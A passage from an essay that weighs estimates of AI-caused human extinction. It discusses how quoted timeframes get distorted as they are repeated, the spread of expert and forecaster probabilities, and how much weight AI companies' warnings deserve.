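Dates also change as people repeat them. Evan Hubinger's estimate of the chance of extinction covered the next ten years, to 2036. The summary at the top of the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) gave his probability for "this decade", which ends about six years sooner. Other warnings are too vague to be distorted in this way, or ever to be shown wrong. Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher, spoke of "meaningful risk" of losing control "in the very near term", according to Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic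 researcher’s human extinction warning*.

Extinction has no good reference class, because no past case involved a danger of this kind, and nobody would have been left to record one that ended in extinction. Individual estimates of the risk also differ in their time frames and conditions. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) reports that Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, puts it at about 50 per cent with no date. It also cites a report that Marcus Williams of OpenAI puts it at 70 per cent within three years if governments do not regulate and companies do not slow down together. If governments did regulate or companies did slow down together, humanity's survival past three years would not show that Williams was wrong.

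Outside opinion is also widely spread. A quarter of the respondents to the 2024 survey put the chance at 1 per cent or less, and another quarter put it at 25 per cent or more. Only a minority thought the chance negligible, so Hanania overstates the disagreement in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* when he concludes that the field "can't agree on anything". In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, people who had proved good at forecasting other subjects gave a median estimate of 0.38 per cent for extinction caused by AI by 2100, against 3 per cent for AI specialists. The forecasters had no AI company to promote, but they had no evidence about future systems either, and AI has advanced a long way since.

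The false-warning rate therefore matters most for extinction, where no test can correct a bad guess at that rate. Someone who first estimates the risk at 1 per cent, like the least worried quarter of researchers, would raise it to between 1.5 and 8 per cent after hearing a company's warning, depending on how cynical they were about the company. Even that increase may be too large, because most AI researchers had already heard the companies' warnings when they answered the survey in December 2024. Anyone who starts from their estimates and then adds the warnings is partly counting the same evidence twice.
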